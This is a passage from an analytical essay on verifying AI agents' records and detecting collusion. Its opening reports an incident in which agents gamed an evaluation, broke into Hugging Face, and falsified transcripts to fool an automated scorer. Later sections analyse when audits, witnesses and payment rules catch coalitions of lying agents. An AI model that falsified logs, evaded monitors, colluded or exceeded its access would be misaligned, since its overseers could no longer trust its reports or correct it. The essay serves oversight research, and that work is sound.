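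Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. A transcript is the log of an agent's reasoning, its commands (known as tool calls) and their results. So the agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to get the answers, and set out to falsify their transcripts. At least 20% of them expressed clear interest in tampering, but they almost never reasoned about deceiving human readers.

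OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had a correct flag, even though this did not raise their scores.

The agents expected somebody to audit the record, which seems to have deterred many of them from the simplest cheat, handing in the flag. They then worked on corrupting the record and on breaking into a company unrelated to their task. This is a single incident, and an agent with an impossible task had little to lose by trying. Still, anyone who proposes to deter agents by reading their logs should expect some of them to try to corrupt the logs.

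#### What happened to the record

Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, or about 7%. These transcripts show a command or a result that differs from what really happened. In one test, a command that should have printed one word appears with a different word as its output. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials, and a more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. Their search also missed some cases they knew about from elsewhere, so 96 is a minimum.

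The agents had less success changing earlier entries. Many wanted to erase the record of when they first saw a flag they weren't supposed to have. They often edited log files in their own workspaces, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's system recorded separately. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful edit of an earlier entry. They can't rule one out, partly because agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure after the study period ended on July 13. The researchers used a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on July 20, after that takeover.

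So the stored entries probably survived unchanged, and the known falsehoods were already in them when they were recorded. A Merkle tree with outside witnesses would have proved whether the entries had changed, but it would also have preserved all 96 falsified transcripts exactly as the agents made them.

OpenAI's own account is hard to reconcile with this. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their logs, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool calls "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered results in the actual transcripts, which OpenAI had supplied. There was no scorer, but they guess that one would have read those same transcripts. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use some other log, but OpenAI doesn't describe one. Unless it does, the investigators' account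 is better supported, because they can point to the altered output.

The investigators spent much of their effort making up for an ordinary, incomplete log. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to recover them, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Workspace resets had also erased the record of an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

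To estimate how much was missing overall, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93, and for all but one of the rest they could at least name a likely agent. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. For an earlier, hand-picked set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI put coverage at roughly 30%. Both estimates depended on the board, which was never meant for auditors, because the gaps could not have been found from the transcripts alone.

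#### Who was reading?

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI tested its monitors after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

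A security tool did flag suspicious scanning inside the research network on June 27. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an earlier improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An outage on July 4 led to a second investigation, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which wiped the message board. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents were communicating again by the next day.

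OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European policy think tank cep, distinguishes being able to detect misconduct in one transcript from raising an alarm across millions of them.

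Even after the attack, reading the record took a lot of work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on this same model. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case it did not explicitly say that an agent's misleading description of malicious code was deceptive. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

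#### The agents' own signatures

Anyone could post on the agents' board under any name, and on July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. CDA23, an agent coordinating others, then published a public key and began signing its messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files.

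Several agents checked the signatures before they acted, but at least one seems to have trusted a signed message without checking. Nothing outside the board connected a key to the agent that claimed it, so a valid signature showed only that whoever had posted the key had posted again. No log can establish more than that about authorship without an outside check on identity. Secure records are also useful to conspirators. The signatures were good enough for these agents, who needed to know whether an order to wait or go ahead came from their usual coordinator.

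### What would a better record need?

The July falsifications worked because the agents could access the software that carried out and reported their commands. A separate component, never the agent itself, should therefore write the official record of an agent's actions. This component should run on a machine the agent can't control and sign each entry with a key the agent can't read.

That makes falsification harder, though still possible. An agent that breaks into the recorder's machine also gets the key. If the agent has tampered with the computer where its commands run, the recorder may receive a false result and sign it. A second record, kept by the system the agent contacted, helps with this. If an agent's transcript shows a harmless request to a database, the database's own log should show the same request.

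Each entry should also contain the hash of the one before, as in the DeepMind ledger. An intruder who holds the signing key can still alter an entry and rebuild everything after it, so the recorder has to send signed tree heads to outside witnesses frequently. If it sends one every minute, an intruder can rewrite no more than about the last minute without contradicting a head that a witness has kept. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a further precaution. The recorder derives a new key after every entry and erases the old one, so an intruder can't forge entries for the period before the break-in.

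Timestamps should come from a clock outside the agent's control, and they can be checked against the tree heads. If the 09:40 head covers 500 entries and the 09:41 head covers 510, entry 505 went into the log between those times. This establishes only when somebody logged the claim. The event it describes may have happened earlier or not at all.

Gaps are the hardest to show, because a missing entry has no hash. One way to make them visible is for the recorder to number its entries, write one before and one after each action, and add a signal at regular intervals even when nothing is happening. If a reset wipes the agent's workspace, the log will still show an action that started but has no recorded finish, and the regular signals will stop. An agent on the July message board did something similar for its own purposes. It posted automatic signals at regular intervals so that the others would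 know from a break in the signals that a reset had happened.

A tamper-evident log misses any action that bypasses the recorder. To catch every action, the recorder has to be on the only route from the agent to the outside world, and in July the agents found several other routes.

### What do current proposals and law ask for?

OpenAI's published response to the incident focuses on isolating agents, monitoring their reasoning, training them better and escalating warnings sooner. The plan does not include signing transcripts or linking them by hashes. Better isolation would make the existing transcripts harder to falsify, but an outside investigator would still have to take OpenAI's word that they were complete.

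The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a project called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), whose design generalises Certificate Transparency. An issuer signs a statement, for example that a piece of software passed a certain test. A transparency service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt containing a signed proof that the log includes the statement. Anyone with the statement and receipt can verify both without contacting the service.

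SCITT's designers had software supply chains in mind. Individual contributors have submitted drafts that would adapt it to the actions of AI systems, but the IETF has not endorsed them. The architecture document states the limit discussed above: issuers can make false statements, and registration only proves that an issuer made them. A service's registration policy could partly address this, for instance by refusing any report of an agent's action that lacks the signature of an approved recorder.

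European law requires much less. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. Companies that provide or deploy these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These provisions do not mention hashes, signatures or witnesses. The Act has a general cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, but a company could satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a text file that its own staff or agents can edit.

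The duty also isn't in force yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

cep argues that the July incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. The same exemption would cover logging, so if cep is right, the Act would not have required OpenAI to keep any record of what these agents did.

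## When does cross-checking expose a lie that several agents share?

A tamper-evident log can't expose a false delivery report unless somebody compares the report with other evidence. How often that comparison exposes the lie depends on who makes the comparison, what they can observe, and whether the liars could agree on their answers beforehand.

### Drawing two checkers at random

Suppose the warehouse owner has every claim checked by two agents drawn at random from the nine that didn't make the claim. One of the four colluding agents reports a delivery that never happened. Three of the nine possible checkers are its partners, and the other six are outsiders.

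There are 36 ways to draw two agents from nine. Partners always confirm the lie. Outsiders may have seen little of the loading bay, so suppose each notices the lie with probability 0.05, independently of the other. The probability that at least one of two outsiders notices it is then 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

| Checkers drawn | Chance with a coalition of four | Chance with a coalition of seven | Chance that someone notices |
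| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two partners | 3/36 | 15/36 | 0 |
| One partner, one outsider | 18/36 | 18/36 | 0.05 |
| Two outsiders | 15/36 | 3/36 | 0.0975 |

If capture, storage and tracing never fail, the exposure probability for a coalition of four is

*d* = (18/36 × 0.05) + (15/36 × 0.0975) ≈ 0.066.

For a coalition of seven it is

*d* = (18/36 × 0.05) + (3/36 × 0.0975) ≈ 0.033.

If each phantom delivery earns $1,000, exposure would have to cost the liar about $15,200 to deter the coalition of four and about $30,200 to deter the coalition of seven.

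Members of the coalition of four fill both checking places only one time in 12, so the coalition usually escapes detection because outsiders miss the lie. If outsiders noticed every lie, *d* would be 33/36, or about 0.92. Adding more inattentive checkers helps much less. Even if all nine other agents checked every claim, the probability that at least one of the six outsiders would notice a lie is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 0.26. Giving two checkers the weighbridge readings would usually help the owner more than adding seven checkers who have to guess.

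The owner also has to draw the checkers after the claim is in the record. If the owner names them in advance, the coalition can wait until both checkers are partners and lie only then, which reduces *d* to zero.

Honest checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the agents make 1,000 claims, ten of them lies by the coalition of four, and each checker disputes 1% of true claims. The owner should expect about 20 disputes over true claims and fewer than one over a lie, so an unresolved dispute is weak evidence of a lie.

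### One honest witness

Computer networks that several organisations run together have a similar problem, because any of the operators might tamper with its own machines. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, described a system that catches misbehaving computers in such networks and produces proof. It works like this:

1. Each computer logs every message it sends or receives and links the entries by hashes. With each message it sends a signed copy of its latest hash, which commits it to everything in its log up to that point.
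2. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed acknowledgement, so neither side can later deny the exchange.
3. Each computer has a set of witnesses. Everyone who receives a signed hash from it passes the hash on to them, and they check that all the hashes fit a single log. This catches a computer that shows its partners a split view.
4. The witnesses regularly fetch the log and replay it. They start a clean copy of the software the computer is supposed to run, feed it the logged inputs, and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

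A mismatch in the replay proves a fault, and anyone can repeat the test. If a computer doesn't respond to requests for its log, the others mark it as suspect and can stop interacting with it until it responds.

The guarantee requires only that each faulty computer have at least one correct witness. Then, if a fault affects any correct computer, every correct computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect the faulty computer or one of its accomplices. No correct computer is ever exposed. Colluding witnesses can keep quiet about a fault, but they can't outvote the correct witness, because witnesses don't vote, and they can't invent proof against a correct computer.

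In the warehouse, a liar in the coalition of four has three partners, so four witnesses always include an outsider. A coalition of seven would require seven witnesses. In a large system, designers can draw witnesses at random and accept a small risk. Suppose 1,000 agents take part, 40% of them collude, and the designers tolerate a 1% chance that any agent at all ends up with only colluding witnesses. According to the formula in the paper, the number of witnesses each agent needs is

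ln(1 − 0.99^(1/1000)) / ln 0.4 ≈ 12.6,

which rounds up to 13. If 70% collude, it is 33.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a small conspiracy. In a shared email network, three computers that held the main copies of a stored item all replied that it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply. Without it, they could have kept denying that the item existed indefinitely. But the protection cut the capacity of four file servers to about a third when each had two witnesses, because every server also had to redo the work of two others.

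Replay cannot expose some lies, such as false reports about the outside world. A faulty weather station can report a light breeze as a heavy gale, and a replay will process that false reading correctly and find no fault. Detecting the error takes another weather station or a satellite image. A claim that forty pallets arrived also needs independent evidence. PeerReview also misses misconduct among colluders if it never affects a message to an honest computer.

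### Why replay works badly for language models

The replay test only works on software that always gives the same output for the same input. Language models normally choose each word partly at random. A recorder could store the random seed, the number that determines those choices, as PeerReview does for ordinary programs. But the output can still vary, because servers process many users' requests together, and a different mix of requests can change how the arithmetic rounds. If that changes one word, it can change every word after it. An operator can prevent this, but doing so usually makes the model slower. A witness would also need a copy of the model, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their leading models.

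More seriously, even with perfect reproducibility, PeerReview can't catch a model that lies because of how its developer trained it. PeerReview defines correct behaviour as whatever a clean copy of the software does, and a clean copy given the same inputs will tell the same lie, so the agent will pass. A replay could still show that a contractor had secretly swapped the model or changed its instructions, provided the witness knew which model and instructions the agent was supposed to use.

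The signed receipts and the witnesses are still useful without the replay. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that where a system has written rules, auditors could check a log against those rules instead of replaying it. One such rule in the warehouse is that the number of pallets that arrived must equal the number that left plus the number still in stock. To get 40 phantom pallets past this check, the coalition also has to invent 40 dispatched pallets or falsify the stock count.

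### Questioning the witnesses separately

Police question suspects in separate rooms to keep them from adjusting their stories to each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991), in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, showed mathematically how powerful this can be. A verifier with limited computing time questions two provers, who have unlimited computing power and want the verifier to accept a mathematical statement. The provers may plan together beforehand, but neither can hear the other's questioning.

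In one method, the verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. If there are 20 questions and the statement is false, the provers have at least about a 1/20 chance of being caught in each round, however they cheat. Over 100 rounds, their chance of escaping is at most about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The method works even if the provers talk between rounds.

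The method works because the second prover sees only one question and can't tailor its answer to whatever else the verifier asked the first. The pair therefore have to keep to a story they fixed in advance, whereas a lone prover can adapt each answer to the questions so far. That difference seems to matter a great deal, because a verifier with two separated provers can check statements whose proofs are exponentially long.

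But a fixed story may still be false. Babai and colleagues' verifier can choose questions that will probably expose a false statement, whatever answers were fixed in advance. Nobody has such questions for a warehouse, so four agents that have rehearsed "forty pallets at 09:40" can keep giving that answer however often they are questioned separately.

The owner can still ask about details the coalition may not have prepared. Suppose the warehouse has six loading bays and the owner asks which one the lorry used. If the four liars haven't discussed it and each guesses independently, the chance that they all give the same answer is 1 in 216. An honest agent at the scene has to be able to answer the question, or honest agents will fail the test too.

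### Committing to an answer before anyone reveals one

A live public log undoes this separation. The first liar posts "bay 4", and its three partners read the entry and post the same, so they don't need a private channel. Honest agents may also drift towards earlier entries. For example, an agent that isn't sure whether it counted 38 pallets or 40 may settle on 40 after reading that another agent counted 40.

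The owner can fix this by making everyone commit to an answer before anyone reveals one:

1. The owner publishes a question and a deadline.
2. Each agent writes down its answer, its own name and a long random string. It hashes all of this together and posts only the hash.
3. After the deadline, each agent publishes its answer and its random string. Anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the agent hasn't changed its answer.

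The random string is necessary because there are only six bays. Without it, a partner could hash all six possible answers and see which one matched. The name stops an agent from posting a copy of another agent's hash, waiting for that agent to reveal its answer, and then revealing the same one. The owner also has to treat a failure to reveal as a false claim. Otherwise a liar who sees that its answer will conflict with the others can stay silent.

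Committing first stops the agents from coordinating through the log, but if the four can exchange private messages before the deadline, they will still agree on bay 4. A short deadline and restricted communication make this harder, but OpenAI's agents built their July message board inside a system that was supposed to isolate them. Committing first also slows honest work, since nobody can use an answer until the deadline passes. An owner could limit the delay by keeping the ordinary log live and using sealed answers for a random sample of deliveries.

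### Paying for informative agreement

Sometimes nobody can check a claim directly, such as one about the quality of a shipment, and the owner has only several agents' opinions. Peer prediction is a way to reward honesty in that situation. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed paying each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's.

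Paying agents just for agreeing with each other wouldn't work, as their worked example shows. In warehouse terms, a shipment is equally likely to be good or poor. An inspector who opens one pallet finds it sound 85% of the time if the shipment is good and 45% of the time if it is poor. If the inspector finds a damaged pallet, the shipment is more likely to be poor, but there is still a 54% chance that a second inspector will open a sound one. An inspector who is paid for agreeing should therefore report "sound".

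Under peer prediction, the owner turns each report into a forecast of what the other inspector will say. "Damaged" becomes a forecast that the other will report "sound" with probability 0.54, while "sound" becomes a forecast of 0.71. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other inspector's actual report. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. An inspector who has found damage, and expects the other to be honest, can expect these scores:

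- for reporting "damaged", 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69
- for reporting "sound", 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honesty pays better, and it does so without anyone ever finding out whether the shipment was good.

This depends on the other inspector being honest. Suppose all the inspectors stop opening pallets and always report "sound". Each then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, whereas honest inspectors average about −0.63. An inspector who reports "damaged" while the others report "sound" scores ln 0.54, or −0.62. So always reporting "sound" is also a Nash equilibrium, and it gives every inspector a higher average score than honest reporting.

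Miller and colleagues acknowledge the risk of collusion. They suggest funding each reporter's payment out of another's, so that the whole group can't gain at once, and waiting until all the reports are in before choosing at random which ones to compare. An owner who sees suspicious patterns could also bring in an outside expert. They leave open whether a smaller coalition could profit at the expense of honest reporters, which is what the four warehouse agents would try to do.

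The method also requires that one agent's observations help predict another's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a proposed scheme for eliciting honest grades that failed this requirement. It scored graders against a number unrelated to their observations, so it couldn't reward honesty. An agent that only approves invoices and never sees the goods would pose the same problem in the warehouse.

#### What people did when paid this way

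*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled experiment on whether people settle on the truthful equilibrium. Players recruited online were told a Halloween story in which each of them secretly received either an M&M or a gummy bear from a house, then told a clown which type they claimed to have. The clown paid each player based on that player's claim and the others'. The players could not send messages, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims.

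The researchers tried four versions of peer prediction and one with flat pay.

| Payment rule | What players did |
| --- | --- |
| Three players; everyone claiming M&M's pays most | Games in which all claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%; about 5% ended truthful |
| Three players; either shared answer pays the same | 36% of games settled on everyone claiming gummy bears; under 4% ended truthful |
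| Four players; no equilibrium in which all make the same claim | Under 5% of games settled on a split false pattern; none ended truthful |
| Four players; identical claims pay $0.15, against an average of $0.50 for the truth | Under 2% of games settled on M&M's; none ended truthful |
| Flat $0.90 a round, playing alone | Two thirds of players told the truth throughout |

Players who couldn't talk found a shared false answer just by watching each other's reports. When the researchers made that answer unattractive, players mostly stopped giving it but didn't become truthful. Many seem to have experimented or answered almost at random.

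The comparison with flat pay is imperfect because the players on flat pay were alone and had nobody to imitate. The instructions also told everyone that false claims were acceptable, and telling the truth took the least effort when pay didn't depend on the answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to cases where telling the truth takes much more effort than answering strategically. That could include a language model that can invent a pallet count in one sentence but needs many steps to count the pallets, though their experiment didn't test such a case.

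Theorists have looked for better payment rules. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds a punishment when everyone gives the same report. In a warehouse, that rule would punish ten honest agents for all correctly reporting that forty pallets arrived. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues that peer prediction makes things worse if the overseer can check some reports against the truth. A warehouse owner with a working weighbridge should probably weigh a random sample of deliveries and pay a flat rate for the rest.

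### Four scouts, one of them lying

An agent can also use conflicting reports to learn which reporters to ignore. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models do this. In each episode, a model had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Its only information came from four scouts, scripted programs that reported on overlapping parts of the world. One scout told lies that mattered to the decisions, at a rate fixed in advance. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable.

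Routing decisions became less accurate as the researchers raised the rate of lying. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the smaller Sonnet models dropped to 62%. Newer models generally did better across four scenarios. The contradictions were available to every model, so much of the difference came from how the models used them.

Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that ignores a scout once two other scouts have contradicted it. With one liar among four scouts, the rule never ignores an honest scout, because only the liar will contradict one. Up to three scouts can contradict the liar.

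Now suppose two of the four scouts tell the same lie. Every scout is then contradicted by two others, so the rule can't separate the liars from the honest scouts and would drop all four. It can do even worse if only three scouts can see the place in question and two of them lie. The honest scout then has two contradictions against it and each liar has only one, so the rule drops the only scout telling the truth.

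By the same reasoning, if there are *t* liars, an honest reporter can face *t* contradictions, so the rule must require at least *t* + 1 before it drops anyone. Catching a liar then takes at least *t* + 1 honest reporters who saw the same thing, or 2*t* + 1 reporters in all. Two liars require five scouts. The warehouse coalition of four requires nine agents with a view of the same bay, five of them honest, so ten agents are barely enough. A coalition of seven would require fifteen, so counting contradictions among the ten cannot work, and only evidence from outside the group can help.

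A lie may also be more persuasive when several agents tell it, as it was in Nakamura and colleagues' meeting task. Anthropic's scouts didn't collude, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well its models would handle agents that do.

An outsider with the decisive evidence also has to speak up and be believed. Anthropic tested this in groups of four agents choosing between two options, for instance in hiring. Facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. None of these groups included a liar. If four agents confirm a delivery and a fifth has an odd weighbridge reading, many current models might well side with the four.

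### Do different agents collude less than copies?

In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI safety researchers were too quick to assume that advanced AI systems would collude. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his case. He thinks collusion is easy for a few similar systems that can talk freely and watch each other's actions over many rounds, but fragile among many systems with different histories, knowledge and goals, especially if their communication is limited and one defector can ruin the plan. Designers can choose the conditions that make collusion fragile, and often have other reasons to. For example, anyone who wants good answers will ask several different systems to propose them and several others to criticise them.

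Drexler claims only that designers can build groups of AI systems in which collusion fails, so an example of a group that colludes doesn't refute him. Critics reply that very capable systems could predict each other's choices well enough to cooperate without communicating, and that copies of one system have no reason to betray each other. Drexler answers the point about copies by saying that the agent that checks should not be a copy of the agent that acts.

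Some evidence suggests that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds, in a theoretical model of repeated pricing, that fewer collusive outcomes remain stable when sellers differ in patience or in access to data. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals blocked nearly all of GPT-4.1's alliances. A large number of agents is less reassuring on its own. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and an agent that declined to take part did nothing to stop the others.

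Copies of an AI agent behave alike even when nobody arranges it. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same programming project at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated game where each player does better by betraying a cooperative partner, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which left them all worse off. Agents selling identical goods matched prices to the penny through a public listings board after the researchers removed every direct communication channel.

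This makes the surprise question about loading bays a weaker test. The figure of one in 216 assumed that four liars would guess independently. If each liar had a 60% chance of picking the same favourite bay, as 18 in 30 did with the branch name, all four would pick it about one time in eight. A bay number and a branch name are different kinds of choice, so the exact figure means little, but four copies could plausibly improvise matching answers much more often than four unrelated agents.

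Similarity also makes honest checkers less useful. If all nine other agents check a phantom delivery and each of the six outsiders has an independent 5% chance of noticing, the probability that at least one catches it is 0.26. If all six run on the same model, see the same data and miss the same clues, either all of them notice or none do, and the probability is 0.05. For real copies, the probability would be somewhere in between, because they differ in what they have read and where they are working.

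Using checkers that run on different models should help, though perhaps less than expected. Gradient Institute (2026), an Australian research organisation, warns that models from different developers can share blind spots if the developers used similar data and training methods. Giving the checkers different evidence may be a better safeguard, since two copies of one model are unlikely to make the same mistake if one reads the weighbridge and the other reads the haulage company's own records. How much diversity is enough remains unknown. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, still wants to fund studies of how agents' similarity and number affect collusion.

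## Does lying together become more costly over time?

If two agents drawn at random check each claim, a coalition of four that invents a delivery runs a 6.6% risk of exposure, and a coalition of seven runs a 3.3% risk. Neither figure is very frightening. But the coalition wants to invent deliveries every week, and it runs the risk again each time. If the checks are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of *T* false claims leads to exposure is

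1 − (1 − *d*)^*T*.

| False claims | Coalition of four | Coalition of seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 29% | 15% |
| 20 | 74% | 49% |
| 50 | 97% | 81% |

Exposure is close to certain in the long run, but the coalition collects $1,000 per delivery until then, so the scheme may still be profitable. If exposure ends the scheme, a coalition of four makes 1/*d*, or about 15, phantom deliveries on average, which bring in about $15,200. The penalty has to reach that amount to remove the gain. A coalition of seven averages about 30 deliveries, so the penalty has to reach about $30,200. These are the same penalties that would deter a single lie.

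More generally, a coalition that plans to lie *T* times, or until somebody exposes it, can expect a profit of

(*g*/*d* − *S*) × (1 − (1 − *d*)^*T*).

The number of lies appears only in the second factor, which is always positive. If *S* is $5,000, a coalition of four that plans 20 phantom deliveries still expects to make about $7,600, despite a 74% chance of exposure. If the risk and penalty stay constant, the twentieth lie costs no more than the first, and a long record only magnifies whatever incentive there was to tell one lie.

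### Old lies as a liability

Lying can stop being profitable if the penalty grows with the number of past lies. Suppose that after catching one phantom delivery, the owner checks the coalition's earlier reports, finds all the false ones, takes back all the money gained from the lies and charges another $4,000. A coalition of four telling its eleventh lie then risks $15,000 to gain $1,000. With a 6.6% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $984, slightly less than the gain. For the twelfth lie, the expected loss rises to $1,050, which is more than the gain. A coalition of four that reasons this way stops after 11 deliveries, if it gets that far, and a coalition of seven stops after 26. Under a fixed penalty of $5,000, neither would ever have a reason to stop.

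A lasting record can make lying more costly over time if one exposed lie leads the owner to reopen the old entries and the contractor can still pay.

Later honest entries can also expose old lies, so the risk grows as lies accumulate. Forty nonexistent pallets stay on the stock list until someone records them as shipped, and an honest agent may count the shelf before then. Suppose the coalition adds one lie a week, and each lie still in the record has a 1% chance every week of contradicting a new honest entry. One lie is at risk in the first week and twenty are at risk in the twentieth, so the chance of exposure by this route alone is 42% after ten weeks and 88% after twenty. If each lie could contradict only entries from its own week, the chance after twenty weeks would be 18%.

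A careful coalition will therefore prefer lies that it doesn't have to keep up. It can record the nonexistent pallets as scrapped the next morning, or switch to billing for repairs that nobody made. Language-model agents may also find it easier than people do to stay consistent, since an agent can reread everything its partners have entered before adding a new claim.

An entry that passes today's checks might fail better ones later. If 20 false reports have survived and a new tool has an independent 5% chance of catching each one, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a human example. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's forensic laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors about its unsound methods before making them public in 1998. A later official review found that at least 26 of the 28 dedicated hair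 analysts had given misleading testimony, and the authorities began to re-examine old convictions.

AI makes this kind of rereading much easier, as it did for the investigators of the July incident, who left most of the transcripts to a language model. But the owner has to keep the evidence as well as the claims. No future tool can compare a delivery report with gate-camera footage that the owner deleted after thirty days. Somebody also has to want to examine the records. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed black men with syphilis for decades and did not give them penicillin when it became available. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the researchers published their findings in medical journals. The scandal broke only in 1972, when Peter Buxtun, an employee of the service, alerted the press.

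### Lies that no outsider can notice

The figure of 74% after 20 claims relies on independent checks, and on each lie being about as easy to notice as any other. Suppose instead that half of all possible lies are of a kind no outsider can notice, such as deliveries to a loading bay where only coalition members work. To keep the average *d* at 0.066, let the other half have a *d* of 0.131. There are then three cases:

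- If the coalition picks its lies at random, the chance of exposure after 20 claims is still 74%.
- If circumstances tie each coalition to one kind of lie, and half of the coalitions happen to have the invisible kind, the average chance is 47% after 20 claims and never goes above 50%.
- If the coalition knows which kind is invisible and keeps to it, the chance is zero, however long the record gets.

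An auditor who knows only the average detection rate can't tell these cases apart. The last case is the most worrying, because agents that work in the warehouse every day probably have a good idea of who can see what.

Checkers with shared blind spots, such as copies of one model, cause a milder version of the same problem, because twenty of them could catch few more lies than one would.

Even rare surprise inspections of the hidden bay would help. If each lie there had a 1% chance of exposure, the cumulative chance would be 18% after 20 lies and 63% after 100. A 1% chance is still a weak deterrent, since a lie worth $1,000 would need a penalty of $100,000 to deter it, but a coalition that kept lying there would eventually be exposed.

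### Why the next lie may look cheaper

Each lie that goes uncaught gives a coalition more reason to doubt that anyone is checking. Suppose the four agents start out thinking it equally likely that the owner runs the random checks and that nobody reads the record at all. After 20 lies without trouble, the probability they assign to anyone checking falls from 50% to about 20%, by Bayes' rule. The risk they see in the next lie falls from 3.3% to 1.3%, so the penalty needed to deter it rises from about $30,500 to about $74,500. This can happen even if the owner has been checking all along and the random checks have missed the lies by chance.

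*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) analyses a similar situation, in which a firm doesn't know whether an inspector can step up its audits or is stuck at a low rate. After enough missed audits, the firm expects few audits even from an inspector who is trying as hard as possible, so the inspector's willingness to act no longer restores deterrence. Under certain conditions, a finite run of missed audits can be enough to cause this, though the model doesn't show that such a run will always happen. This result gives the warehouse owner a reason to publicise every exposure, including the trivial ones.

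An agent that learns how much lying triggers a penalty may still fail to stay just under that level. In a simulated marketplace described in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a language model was told to lie just little enough to escape a penalty, but it lied far more than that.

Delay also weakens a penalty. Suppose the owner discovers a phantom delivery ten weeks late, and each week there is a 10% chance that the contractor has gone out of business or disappeared. Only about 35% of contractors will still be there to pay, so the penalty for the coalition of four has to rise from $15,200 to about $43,700. An agent started for one afternoon's deliveries won't exist by then, so the penalty has to fall on whoever ran it or on a reputation that lasts after the agent is gone.

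Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, argues that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, as long as it stays secret until the conspirators have what they want. A 97% cumulative chance of exposure therefore gives an owner little protection if most of that chance comes after the money has gone.

Delay might destabilise agents' behaviour as well as weaken deterrence. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* presents a mathematical model in which agents benefit from misbehaving, and an institution punishes them according to an alarm signal that lags behind events. Beyond a critical delay, the steady mix of good and bad behaviour becomes unstable in a way that typically produces cycles. In the warehouse, the owner might crack down on last month's lies after the agents have already become careful, then relax just as they start lying again.

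### Small fines often or large fines rarely

An owner who can't raise the chance of detection, *d*, may want to raise the penalty, *S*, instead. In Becker's model, checking a tenth as often and fining ten times as much leaves the incentive unchanged for anyone who cares only about the average payoff.

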